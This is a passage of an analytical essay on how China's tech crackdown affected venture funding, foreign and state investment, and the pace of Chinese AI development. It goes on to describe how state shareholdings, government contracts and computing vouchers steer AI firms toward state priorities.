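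Covid is harder to rule out. The year before the guidelines, from February 2020 to January 2021, was the first year of the pandemic, when people turned to online lessons, games and deliveries. Investors may have put unusually large sums into those businesses and unusually little into others. If so, a return to normal in 2021 would have produced part of the gap even without a crackdown. Rong and colleagues checked that the two groups had moved in parallel before February 2021, but every month they checked fell within the pandemic. They also compared the exposed industries with the 41 others whose companies had the most similar descriptions, and found a gap of about the same size. Covid is therefore less likely to explain the whole gap, but it could still explain part of it.

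The study also cannot separate the effect of the guidelines from that of the rest of the campaign, which began three months before they took effect and continued throughout the following year. The 22.66% is best read as a rough estimate of how the crackdown's whole first year affected the platforms' surroundings, relative to other industries.

The evidence on AI is mostly indirect. None of the 41 exposed industries is defined by AI, so most AI start-ups were probably in the comparison group or among the 16 favoured industries. This suggests that AI developers outside the platforms were more likely to gain than lose from the shift.

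### A record year, then a slump

The national totals for 2021 support this reading. Venture investors put $130.6 billion into China that year, up about 50% from $86.7 billion in 2020, according to research firm Preqin's figures in Caixin's *China Venture Funding Hits Record $131 Billion Despite Crackdown* (2022). Some investors stopped signing deals in the summer, after the Didi review and the tutoring order, but activity picked up again within weeks.

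Monthly data show a similar pattern. Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou (2024), in *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment*, searched the number of Chinese venture deals from 2010 to 2022 for sudden stops, defined by how far growth fell below its recent average. They found one in 2016 and early 2017, one in late 2018, soon after the trade war with the United States began, and one in early 2022, during widespread Covid lockdowns, but none in 2021.

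But a record year does not show that the crackdown was harmless. Venture investment boomed worldwide in 2021, and it grew faster in the United States and Europe than in China. Venture funds also often take several years to invest the money they raise. If the crackdown discouraged pension funds or wealthy families from committing new money in 2021, the effect on start-ups would appear only when existing funds ran down.

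Chinese venture investment did slump afterward. It fell to $33 billion in 2024, 32% less than the year before, according to Crunchbase figures cited in Groenewegen-Lau's *DeepSeek's success masks China's weakening innovation model*. Subtracting this from Preqin's $130.6 billion would not give the size of the fall, because the two databases count deals differently. The comparison with Europe is more reliable. The Chinese market was one and a half times the size of Europe's in 2020 but only two thirds as large by 2024. Higher interest rates hit venture capital everywhere after 2021, so this relative decline must come from something particular to China.

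Groenewegen-Lau, an analyst at the Berlin think tank MERICS, attributes the decline to the crackdown, weak economic growth and the conflict with the United States. No study separates their effects on the national total, but the timing offers some guidance. The worst problems began in 2022, when lockdowns and a property crisis weakened the economy and the state was already easing the campaign. The total kept falling in 2023 and 2024, long after regulators had closed most of their cases. The crackdown probably started the decline by damaging confidence in the consumer internet, which had produced the largest returns, but it is a much less convincing explanation for the length of the slump.

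### Why dollar funds left

The evidence of capital flight is strongest for foreign money. Dollar funds, which raise US dollars mostly from foreign investors, had financed the first generation of Chinese internet companies. They accepted high risks, invested in stages, and expected to profit when a company listed in New York. Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that dollar funds raised nearly 14% of all new Chinese venture money in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025. Since total fundraising also shrank over those years, the amount dollar funds raised fell even more steeply than their share.

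Most of the money already invested in China stayed there, because a venture fund cannot easily withdraw from a start-up before somebody buys its stake. This is consistent with Rong and colleagues' finding that investors did not move existing business abroad. Foreign investors did stop replacing that money, but "flight" is a slightly misleading word for what happened.

Wang names several causes, and their timing and the kinds of money they affected make it possible to rank them, though only roughly.

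China's 2018 asset-management rules do little to explain why foreign investors left. They restricted the wealth-management products, sold mainly by banks, through which Chinese savers' money reached venture funds. This cut off the largest domestic source of private money, which helps explain why private Chinese funds could not replace the foreign money. But the rules did not affect dollars raised abroad, so on their own they should have raised the dollar funds' share.

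Political tension between the US and China was already reducing investment before the crackdown began. The share of Chinese venture deals, by value, that involved a foreign investor fell from 54.8% in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023. Liu and colleagues date the sharp drop in the number of deals to mid-2018, when the trade war started. Some of the foreign retreat would therefore have happened even if regulators had not acted against Ant and Alibaba.

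The crackdown then closed the dollar funds' usual exit, a US listing. The Didi case showed foreign investors that Beijing could wreck a successful New York listing within days, and the security reviews that followed in 2022 made this risk permanent for any platform with many users. At the same time, the US Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act threatened to remove Chinese companies from US exchanges unless American inspectors could examine their audits. Both governments were therefore closing the same exit, and there is no data on how much each contributed. Chinese regulators acted first, forcing Didi off the New York exchange before any company had been removed under the US act.

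Foreign investors may also be more sensitive to Chinese regulation than domestic ones. Liu and colleagues looked for this difference after the Cybersecurity Law, which China passed in November 2016 and put into force in June 2017. They compared the monthly number of venture deals in China with the number in nearly 70 other countries, and ended their data in June 2018 to keep the trade war from distorting the results. They chose this law over the 2021 data laws partly because Covid and political tension would have made the later period hard to interpret.

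The number of internet and software deals fell by about 9% after China passed the law and by 18% after it took effect. Deals with only foreign investors fell by 16% and then by 41%, while deals by Chinese investors alone hardly changed. Investment in other industries rose by almost 20%, so investors seem to have switched sectors, much as they did in 2021.

These results depend partly on the method. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a version of difference-in-differences that gives more weight to the countries most like China. The estimated fall in internet and software deals grew to about 36%, but deals by Chinese investors also fell, and the rise in other industries disappeared. The evidence for the fall in internet deals is therefore fairly strong, but it is weaker for the claim that foreign investors retreated while domestic ones stayed, and for a shift between sectors. One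 of their sudden stops also began in March 2016, eight months before China passed the law.

The last major cause was US restrictions on investment in China. In August 2023 President Biden signed an order that banned some US investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology and required investors to notify the government of others. Many international firms split off their Chinese branches, cut staff or left before the order took effect in January 2025. It applied to the industries that Beijing wanted to build up, and it mattered more to AI start-ups than the platform campaign did. In 2025 a founder of a Chinese AI laboratory could reasonably hope that the campaign was over, but American funds that wanted to invest in the laboratory still had to comply with the order.

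Dollar funds had been retreating since 2018, and the crackdown and the two countries' disputes over listings therefore probably account for most of their further decline up to 2023. The American order then accelerated the decline and was the main reason it lasted in AI. A more exact division would be guesswork, because the causes overlap and foreign investors rarely give a single reason for leaving.

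### State money

As private and foreign money shrank, the state's share grew. Wang reports that state-owned capital supplied 82% of new money committed to Chinese venture funds in 2024. Most of the state money flows through government guidance funds, which give public money to local funds and private managers and ask them to raise more from private investors. By the end of 2024, guidance funds had commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion), although this includes some infrastructure projects.

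The state was already a dominant investor before the crackdown. Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023), in *Investing with the Government*, found that between 2015 and 2019 the government was the majority owner of about half the investors in Chinese venture capital and private equity funds. *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*, a brief on the study by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, adds that the state invested about six times as much as private investors did. The definitions differ from Wang's, so the figures do not show a precise trend. They suggest that the crackdown removed alternatives to state investment more than it created the state's role.

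Fund managers cared a great deal about those alternatives. In 2019 Colonnelli and colleagues ran an experiment with Zero2IPO, a Chinese company that matches fund managers with investors. They asked 688 managers, who together handled nearly $1 trillion, to rate 20 made-up investor profiles each. They randomly varied details such as an investor's size, headquarters and links to the government, so any difference in ratings could be traced to a particular feature. The managers knew the profiles were invented, but Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

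On average, the managers preferred investors without government ties. SCCEI estimates that a typical manager would give up nearly $70 million in potential investment to avoid a state investor. The best-performing private managers disliked state money most, while state-owned managers did not mind it. Managers disliked central government agencies the most but were neutral towards local governments, which can help a young company with permits and taxes. Managers who invested in newer technology industries were also more averse to state investors than those in sectors the state already dominated.

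In a follow-up survey of 361 of the managers in 2021, the main complaint was political interference in investment decisions. The managers also mentioned changing government objectives and a lack of professional staff. These opinions do not show that start-ups with state backing do worse, but they suggest that the most capable private funds took state money only when they had no better offer. By 2024, few of those funds can have had a better offer.

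Whether state money replaces private money or drives it away depends on the setting. *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) offers the best evidence that it replaces private money. The paper follows more than 5,000 venture funds that invested in Chinese manufacturing and compares industries that American tariffs hit hard with industries they barely affected. In the hard-hit industries, private funds' chance of investing fell by about 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 2.6%, while that of funds with substantial government money fell by 0.7 points, from an average of 3.7%. State funds mostly kept supporting companies that they or others had already backed, especially those with many patents. In places with more state-backed funds, start-ups hit by the tariffs also filed more patents, perhaps because they were competing for the remaining state money.

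*The Hidden Trade-off in Public Venture Capital*, by Isabelle Zhang, found evidence of crowding out in 280 Chinese cities, which she compared over 20 years, before and after each set up a government venture fund. Early-stage investment rose, but the number of new firms fell, because the increase in industries the city favoured was smaller than the decrease in the rest. Patents that examiners review for originality declined, while design patents, which receive no such review, increased. Zhang also interviewed 22 investors, advisers and lawyers, who told her that private funds follow the state's choices because this makes it easier to win approvals, later funding and permission to list.

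The two studies seem to disagree about innovation because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues looked at manufacturing start-ups that already had venture backing, during a shock, in industries the state had chosen to protect. Zhang counted every new firm in a city, including those the state had no interest in. Together, the studies suggest that state money replaces private money fairly well in favoured industries but poorly elsewhere. Beijing has favoured AI since 2017, so AI start-ups have been in the first group. According to Wang, nearly a quarter of the guidance funds' capital between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms.

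The money comes with conditions that dollar funds seldom imposed. Wang, who interviewed investors and start-up employees in China, reports that a national guidance fund may plan for 15 or 20 years, but the local officials who pass its money on change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. Many require a company to invest part of the money in their area. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals, state or private, also let the investor demand its money back with interest if the company misses a target, such as a date for going public. In about two thirds of such deals the founder is personally liable, and funds have recently begun to pursue founders who cannot pay. These terms are hard on any laboratory that needs years of research before it sells anything.

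State signals also bring investors into the same niches at the same time. Unitree, a robot maker founded in Hangzhou in 2016, attracted little attention for years. After the industry ministry named humanoid robots a priority in November 2023, it quickly raised nearly 1 billion yuan from state-backed funds and from private investors such as Meituan. In the first nine months of 2025, Chinese start-ups that combine AI with robots or other machines raised roughly 50 billion yuan in 610 funding rounds. Wang expects many of these investors to lose their money, but she thinks the rush will also leave China with a few very strong companies, as a similar rush did in electric cars.

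Yet DeepSeek, the lab that did most to restore Beijing's confidence, did not depend on state funds. Groenewegen-Lau points out that it got most of its money from the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. It could therefore avoid the venture market altogether, which few founders can afford to do.

### The recovery in AI

Funding for AI has since recovered. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups was still falling fast in the first quarter of 2025, just after DeepSeek's success. But in the first half of 2026 the sector raised more than 300 billion yuan (about $44.7 billion), more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). Crunchbase counted $33 billion for all Chinese venture investment in 2024, though the two sources define investment differently. At a conference, Cong Yonggang of Fosun Capital, a Chinese venture firm,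 told Yicai that start-ups now sometimes dictate the price and give investors three days to accept it. Several other investors there called the boom a healthy bubble.

A rush of this size shows that the crackdown did not permanently scare investors away from Chinese AI, but the old market may not have returned. The figures cover only AI, and most of the incentives now favour industries that the state supports. A founder with a new shopping or social app may still struggle to raise money.

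Foreign investors are returning, and their money is shifting from offshore dollar funds towards partnerships with Chinese local governments, according to Yicai Global's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups* (2026). CM Venture Capital, a Shanghai firm, has raised dollar funds from multinational companies such as GE, Samsung and BASF, and pairs each fund with an investment vehicle inside China. In November 2026 it agreed to set up yuan funds with development zones in Hohhot and Liuyang. Its founder, Zhou Min, said that state capital had become a major force in funding hard tech and that companies moving from the laboratory to the factory could not do without it.

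American venture firms still mostly stay out of China. In September 2026 The Information's *There's a 'Large Opportunity' in China, Says VC firm Dimension* described them as eager to learn about Chinese start-ups but held back by American and Chinese restrictions on cross-border technology investment. A foreign fund that does invest also has fewer ways to sell its stake, since Chinese regulators vetoed Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Foreign money can still reach Chinese AI firms, but much of it is now invested alongside a local government that has its own plans for them.

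## Whether the crackdown slowed Chinese AI

Investment has returned to Chinese AI, but the lost time is harder to make up. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, no Chinese company had a comparable product. Chinese regulators had spent the previous two years pursuing the companies best placed to build one.

Chinese companies still worked on large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, during the crackdown. People who blame the crackdown say it left the companies unprepared for ChatGPT. In their account, fines and new rules lowered the platforms' profits and the treatment of Jack Ma frightened managers, so the companies spent less on research and avoided expensive projects with no obvious product, including large language models. The evidence for lower profits is good, but the evidence on research spending is mixed.

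### Profits and research budgets

Khoo and colleagues estimated that the antitrust case cut Alibaba's gross margins by 7% to 9%. They found that investors also marked down companies outside the case. Over the whole investigation, Alibaba's shares did 17% to 25% worse than expected, JD.com's 17% to 20% worse, and those of a broader group of competitors 8% to 12% worse. Technology companies pay engineers partly in shares, so losses this large make engineers harder to keep.

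Alibaba's sales growth also slowed, from 41% in the year to March 2021 to 19% in the following year, according to its *Fiscal Year 2022 Annual Report*. In the quarter to March 2023, Alibaba reported that sales grew only 2% and operating income fell 9%. By then the state had been easing the campaign for almost a year, so something else must explain much of that weakness.

*反垄断监管对数字平台企业的经济影响* ("The economic effects of antitrust regulation on digital platform companies"), a 2025 article in a Xiamen University journal, is a case study of Alibaba based on hand-collected documents and financial data. It concludes that Alibaba's profit margins and research spending both fell after the fine, because a company that earns less from its monopoly has less incentive to innovate. The article still supports antitrust enforcement, since it also finds signs that the platforms were tacitly colluding, but it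 recommends that the state pair enforcement with policies that keep companies innovating.

The table shows the size of the fall in billions of yuan, using research and development spending from the companies' annual reports. Alibaba's financial year ends in March, so its figure for 2020 covers the twelve months to March 2021.

| Company | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
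| Alibaba | 43 | 57 | 55 | 57 | 52 | 57 |
| Tencent | 30 | 39 | 52 | 61 | 64 | 71 |
| Baidu | 18 | 20 | 25 | 23 | 24 | 22 |

Alibaba's research spending fell by about 3% in the year after the fine, partly because the previous year included an unusually large charge for employee share awards tied to the value of Ant, which had soared ahead of its planned listing. Excluding share awards, research spending grew that year and then stayed roughly flat for two years.

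Tencent's research spending, by contrast, rose by more than a third between 2021 and 2024. Tencent received light penalties, so the difference is consistent with punishment discouraging research. But Alibaba was also losing shoppers to Pinduoduo and Douyin, which would have strained its budget even without the crackdown. Baidu spent less on research in 2022 than in 2021, even though regulators hardly touched it.

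Alibaba had the money to spend more on research. In the year to March 2024, it spent $12.5 billion (about 90 billion yuan) buying back its own shares, far more than it spent on research. If the crackdown held back Alibaba's research, it probably did so by making managers cautious. Caution is hard to measure, and none of the three companies reports its AI budget separately.

The companies did cut staff heavily. Alibaba's workforce fell from about 255,000 in March 2022 to 205,000 two years later, and Baidu's fell from 45,500 at the end of 2021 to 35,900 at the end of 2024. In May 2022 Alibaba's finance chief, Toby Xu, promised to control costs and shrink businesses that created no long-term value, according to the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba reports slowest ever revenue growth for March quarter*. Alibaba also closed its quantum computing laboratory in late 2023, and Baidu gave its own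 away in early 2024. Both were then investing heavily in language models, so these decisions look more like a change of priorities than a retreat from AI.

### Large models before ChatGPT

China was already behind in language models when the crackdown began. OpenAI released GPT-3, which showed what sheer size could achieve, in June 2020, and no Chinese laboratory had matched it when the Shanghai exchange stopped Ant's listing that November.

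Chinese companies started to build very large models at the height of the crackdown. Caixin's *Alibaba Fights Tencent for Dominance Over AI in China* (2025) reports that Alibaba put Zhou Jingren in charge of both its cloud technology and its research institute, DAMO Academy, which released a large model called M6 within months. In 2021 Tencent began building models with a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In the first half of that year, Huawei and the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced models larger than GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

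M6 and the Beijing academy's model were less capable than their parameter counts suggested. Both used a design called mixture of experts, which activates only a small part of the model for each word. Such a model needs much less computing power to train than an ordinary model of the same size, but it is also less capable.

Chinese companies also used their large models differently. Tencent wanted its models for targeting advertisements, while OpenAI trained its models to follow instructions, using people's ratings of their answers. OpenAI published the method in early 2022 and later used it to build ChatGPT. Any Chinese laboratory could have read the paper, but none turned the method into a product before OpenAI did.

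Singer and Sheehan point to a cause that predates the crackdown. Between 2017 and 2020, Chinese leaders thought of AI as a set of applications, such as computer vision for surveillance, speech recognition and factory automation. Companies such as SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk did very well in facial recognition, where the state was a large customer. By the time language models became important, much of China's AI industry had specialized in computer vision, which probably delayed Chinese AI more than any fine did.

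### Who else ChatGPT surprised

The success of ChatGPT also surprised companies that had faced no crackdown. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had a chatbot, LaMDA, that it had kept from the public. It treated ChatGPT as an emergency and opened a rival, Bard, to the public on 21 March 2023, five days after Baidu presented Ernie Bot. Meta, Amazon and Apple had no competing chatbot. Chinese companies' surprise is therefore weak evidence that the crackdown did any damage.

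Progress after ChatGPT's launch is a better test of whether the crackdown slowed Chinese AI. Triolo and Schaefer wrote in *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* (June 2024) that some close observers believed the top fifteen Chinese companies had matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, by the end of 2023, which would put them about a year behind. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was much harder to match, although by some measures Baidu and the start-up Zhipu AI had done so by mid-2024.

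Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many test results into one index of capability, found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 every model at the frontier was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

### Lockdowns, property and chips

Other shocks hit the same companies within a few months of each other. In early 2022 Alibaba reported its slowest growth to that point, as lockdowns spread and the economy weakened. The property slump deepened over the next two years, with property investment down by 10% and consumers reluctant to spend. Platforms depend on shopping and advertising, so these shocks cut their income. As with venture funding, the timing of the weak budgets of 2022 and 2023 suggests that these shocks were a bigger cause than the crackdown.

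The American chip controls of October 2022 came too late to explain why China had no ChatGPT. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan judge that their early effect was modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia, the main supplier, designed new ones that complied with the rules. In late 2022, though, the controls looked like a threat to the whole industry.

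Most of the stockpiles belonged to the companies that regulators had been punishing. Triolo and Schaefer estimated that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had enough advanced chips for several years, and expected smaller developers to rent computing power from them. According to Caixin, Alibaba's cloud business had more than 230,000 Nvidia chips and 450,000 Chinese ones by the end of 2024. If the state had broken up the platforms or drained their cash, Chinese AI would have been in a much weaker position under the chip controls.

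The controls have since become a more serious obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations. It estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in November 2025, took about a fifth as many, and that GPT-5 took roughly sixteen times as many as Kimi, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. A Chinese laboratory was therefore able to far surpass GPT-4 with a fraction of the computing power, but its American competitors could use much more. Limited access to chips is a far better explanation for why China still trails in 2026 than a campaign that ended four years ago.

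### The new model companies and Alibaba's return

By June 2024 about 50 Chinese companies were developing models, compared with a handful of large developers in the United States. Triolo and Schaefer name seven start-ups at the centre of this wave: Zhipu AI, MiniMax, Baichuan AI, Moonshot AI, 01.AI, StepFun and Model Best. Most were very young, but Zhipu was founded in 2019 and MiniMax in late 2021, in the middle of the crackdown.

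The number of companies was also a weakness, because fifty developers had to share scarce money and computing power. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued that China needed only two or three really good models.

The platforms funded much of the wave of language-model start-ups. Alibaba and Tencent both invested in Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and Baichuan, and Alibaba also gave some start-ups computing power. This complicates the claim that the crackdown stifled Chinese AI. The platforms invested more cautiously in 2021 and 2022, but they could return quickly once language models looked promising. DeepSeek, which did most to close the gap with the United States, took no money from the platforms.

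In February 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, pledged 380 billion yuan ($52.9 billion) for cloud computing and AI over three years. The pledge came a month after DeepSeek's success and a week after Xi's symposium with entrepreneurs. The sum was about as much as the company had invested in the previous decade and about twenty times its 2021 antitrust fine.

That September, Wu said that Alibaba would spend even more and that its final goal was artificial superintelligence, according to the broker's report *阿里巴巴深度解读* (Wang, 2025). US chip restrictions had already hindered its spending. In June, Caixin reported that Alibaba's capital spending was 24.6 billion yuan in one quarter, far below expectations, after Washington restricted a chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

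Alibaba's pledge came after political reassurance, which may suggest that the crackdown had held the company back. But Alibaba also had two other reasons to invest, either of which would have been enough: DeepSeek had just shown what Chinese models could do, and demand for AI on Alibaba's cloud was growing very fast.

### The gap in late 2026

The most recent comparison is Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He took the scores of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found when a publicly available closed model first reached each score. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so his comparison also gives a good picture of the gap between the two countries.

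On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, now scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November, compared with 95 days for its predecessor, Kimi K3, and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 on its release in January 2025. The lag has grown since November and will keep growing until a better Chinese model appears.

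Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can complete. Using 17 sets of test questions, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

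The measured lag also depends on the method. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models every few weeks or months, so progress comes in jumps and two models rarely have the same score. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 120 in July, and a Chinese model scores 110 in September. The gap is two months measured from the July model and eight measured from the January model. Raschka uses the first American model that equals or beats the Chinese one, which tends to understate the lag. His figures also leave out the stronger models that laboratories have not released.

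A gap between models can look much smaller in scores than in time. Caixin (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart.

The gap also varies by skill. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

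On most measures, Chinese models trail the best public American ones by three to six months, and perhaps by up to ten. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the gap may soon grow to as much as nine months, citing export controls, the state of Chinese chips and an American crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

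### How large a delay the evidence allows

The crackdown cannot have delayed Chinese AI by more than fourteen months, the widest gap that Epoch AI measured after 2022. Any delay must have been much shorter, because part of the gap already existed in November 2020 and part came from the industry's focus on computer vision and, after 2022, from the weak economy and the chip shortage. The evidence is consistent with a delay of anywhere from zero to about six months in 2022 and 2023. Any lasting effect on the gap in late 2026 is probably very small, since Chinese laboratories had come within about four months of the frontier by early 2025.

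The crackdown may even have helped Chinese AI in some ways. Engineers who left the platforms could join or found AI start-ups, and consumer apps became less attractive to investors, which may have made AI more appealing. Nobody has measured how many people moved for this reason, so even the direction of the net effect is uncertain.

No study isolates the crackdown's effect on Chinese AI, and it would be hard to design one. Rong and colleagues could estimate its effect on start-up funding because they had data on thousands of deals in 168 industries, some exposed to the crackdown and some not. A study of frontier AI would have only a few companies and a few important models a year. The crackdown also threatened every large Chinese platform at once, which left no similar Chinese company untouched for comparison. The campaign barely touched Huawei and SenseTime, but both were under American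 sanctions, which also affected their research.

American companies are a poor comparison group because they didn't go through China's lockdowns or property slump. The standard tests of language models also changed greatly between 2020 and 2023, so it is hard to say exactly how far behind China was before the crackdown.

The best way to test whether the crackdown slowed Chinese AI would be to track individual researchers and projects inside the platforms, using job records, publications and internal budgets. If Alibaba's language teams shrank after December 2020 while similar teams at less exposed companies grew, the case that the crackdown slowed AI work would be much stronger. The companies have not published the budgets that such a study would need.

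## How firms came to follow state priorities

The crackdown probably did little lasting harm to the pace of Chinese AI, but it may have changed what AI firms work on. Many now do what Beijing would like without being ordered to. They invest in computing infrastructure and robots, adapt their models to Chinese chips and give away model weights. Fear of another campaign, state shareholders, government contracts and cheap computing power could all explain this. American sanctions and self-interest could also explain much of it, so the crackdown's effect is hard to isolate.

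### Memory of punishment

Managers who lived through the 2021 crackdown have to allow for another one. In a hypothetical case, a lending feature would earn a platform 1 billion yuan a year, but its managers see a 2% chance each year that regulators will turn against it and wipe 100 billion yuan off the company's value. The expected loss is 2 billion yuan a year, so the managers drop the feature, although it is legal. A factory-automation project that earns half as much looks better because officials approve of it.

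A loss of 100 billion yuan is plausible. Khoo and colleagues estimate that Alibaba's shareholders lost at least $66 billion over a fine of $2.8 billion. SAMR's demands on Alibaba also went well beyond the offence, and the CAC kept part of its case against Didi secret. Other companies could not tell exactly what to avoid, so they had reason to avoid more than the rules prohibited.

Earlier Chinese campaigns deterred little once companies expected them to pass, so this kind of fear should fade over time. It may have lasted longer after this crackdown because regulators kept all the powers they had used and the state also began to reward the conduct it wanted.

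Executives still take care to show loyalty. Nye and Sun describe the custom of *biaotai*, a public declaration of one's position, and regard it as a condition of access to subsidies, contracts and approvals. Around the annual meeting of China's legislature in March 2026, Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 and Lei Jun of the electronics maker Xiaomi submitted proposals on subjects such as computing capacity and standards for humanoid robots, all close to Beijing's priorities. Such statements are easy to make, so they are better evidence of what executives think officials want to hear than of where their companies' money goes.

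### Golden shares and board seats

Owning shares gives the state a more direct way to influence a company. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) used company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents to study the state as an investor, regulator and buyer. Across 15 "AI national champions", the group that grew out of the National AI Team of 2017, they found that the state owned an average of 6.17% of each company.

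The typical state holding was even smaller than that average. Ten of the 15 companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, had no state equity. Most of the total comes from the camera maker Hikvision, at 41.6%, and the facial recognition company Yitu, at 23.7%.

However, these figures cover only each group's listed parent or main operating company, and the state usually holds golden shares in subsidiaries. These stakes, often about 1%, can bring a board seat or a veto over investments and executive appointments. The Communist Party first proposed such shares in 2013 for state media companies that were taking in private money. A fund under the CAC has since bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent, though Cheng and Lim's table lists both groups at zero. The same fund was among the early state backers of the robot maker Unitree.

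Larger minority stakes can give state shareholders a say in a firm's research. When the state-owned carrier China Mobile agreed to buy 15% of the speech technology company iFlytek, iFlytek set up a strategy committee with at least one member nominated by China Mobile. The committee advises on long-term plans, major investments and research priorities. At the insurer Ping An, the chairman of a Shenzhen state holding company with 5.29% of the shares sits on a similar committee, and Ping An reported that it had adopted all the committee members' suggestions.

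These arrangements show that the state has a formal role in the companies, but not that it has changed a research project. Cheng and Lim believe that state directors make managers more responsive to political signals, but say they did not try to measure outcomes. China Mobile's deal with iFlytek also dates from years before the crackdown. Official favour did not protect TAL Education, the national champion for AI in schools, which was one of the tutoring companies whose main business the state banned in July 2021.

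State money can decide which young companies survive to do research. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that government funds were spread more widely across China than private funds and backed AI firms with weaker early results, although these firms then grew faster. According to SCCEI's brief on the study, *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, 71% of the AI firms that had both kinds of funding received the government's money first. Private funds followed, so a local official's choice can attract far more money than the city puts in. The brief leaves open whether the resulting innovation justifies the cost.

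### The state as a customer

The best measurements of how the state steers AI research concern government contracts from before the crackdown. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) identified 7,837 Chinese firms that worked on facial recognition. They matched these firms against almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 that involved at least one of them.

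A police contract brings a firm income, prestige, official contacts and video of faces for training its software. To isolate the effect of the data, the study compared firms whose first police contract came from an area with many surveillance cameras per resident with firms whose first contract came from an area with few. The first, "data-rich" group probably gained access to much more video. The study then counted the new software each firm registered with the government and used a machine-learning program to sort it into commercial and government products.

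In the three years after the contract, firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products (a 20.2% increase) and 2.9 more government products (a 51.9% increase) than the other group. Serving the police therefore did not crowd out firms' commercial work, but it shifted their output towards what the state was buying.

Firms with data-rich contracts were older and better funded from the start, which could bias the comparison. But the two groups' software output had followed the same trend before the contracts, so the bias is probably small. The sorting of software by customer type is a bigger weakness, because the program chose the right type only about 72% of the time. The study also counts products, which is a poor measure of their quality or originality.

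Cheng and Lim report that contracts and regulations tightly restrict what firms may do with government data, and that many firms prefer public, synthetic or self-collected data. These findings can be true alongside those of the 2022 study, though they seem to contradict part of it. A firm that cannot keep the police's video may still keep the software it trained on it, which the 2022 study counts as the same benefit. China's main data laws also took effect in 2021, after the study's contracts had ended.

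State demand could therefore redirect AI firms years before regulators punished anyone. It also helps explain the industry's heavy focus on computer vision, which left China poorly prepared for language models. Police video is much less useful for training chatbots, so state contracts probably influence today's model developers more through income than through data.

### How a computing voucher works

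Training a large model takes more computing power than most start-ups can buy, and several Chinese cities now help pay for it. A city publishes a list of favoured fields and issues vouchers to companies that work in them. The company rents processing time from a computing centre, often one with government investment, and the voucher covers some or all of the cost.

Suppose a start-up can afford only one of two projects, a shopping assistant or a program that controls warehouse robots, and each needs 8 million yuan of computing. If the city pays half the bill for robotics, the robot project costs the start-up 4 million yuan. The start-up is still free to build the assistant, but the assistant would now need a much higher expected return to be worth choosing.

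According to Nye and Sun, Shenzhen gave more than 40 AI and robotics companies nearly 200 million yuan ($27 million) of such vouchers in March 2025, with a maximum of 10 million yuan per company. The average was therefore under 5 million yuan.

Shanghai followed in July 2025 with vouchers worth up to 100% of a qualifying company's rental costs. Nye and Sun put the programme at 6 billion yuan for computing, 3 billion for models and 1 billion for data. These sums are probably ten times too high, since press reports at the time gave a total of 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) for all three. The mistake is easy to make because large sums in Chinese are given in units of 100 million. The eligible fields included chips, robots, brain-computer interfaces and AI for science, all of them national priorities.

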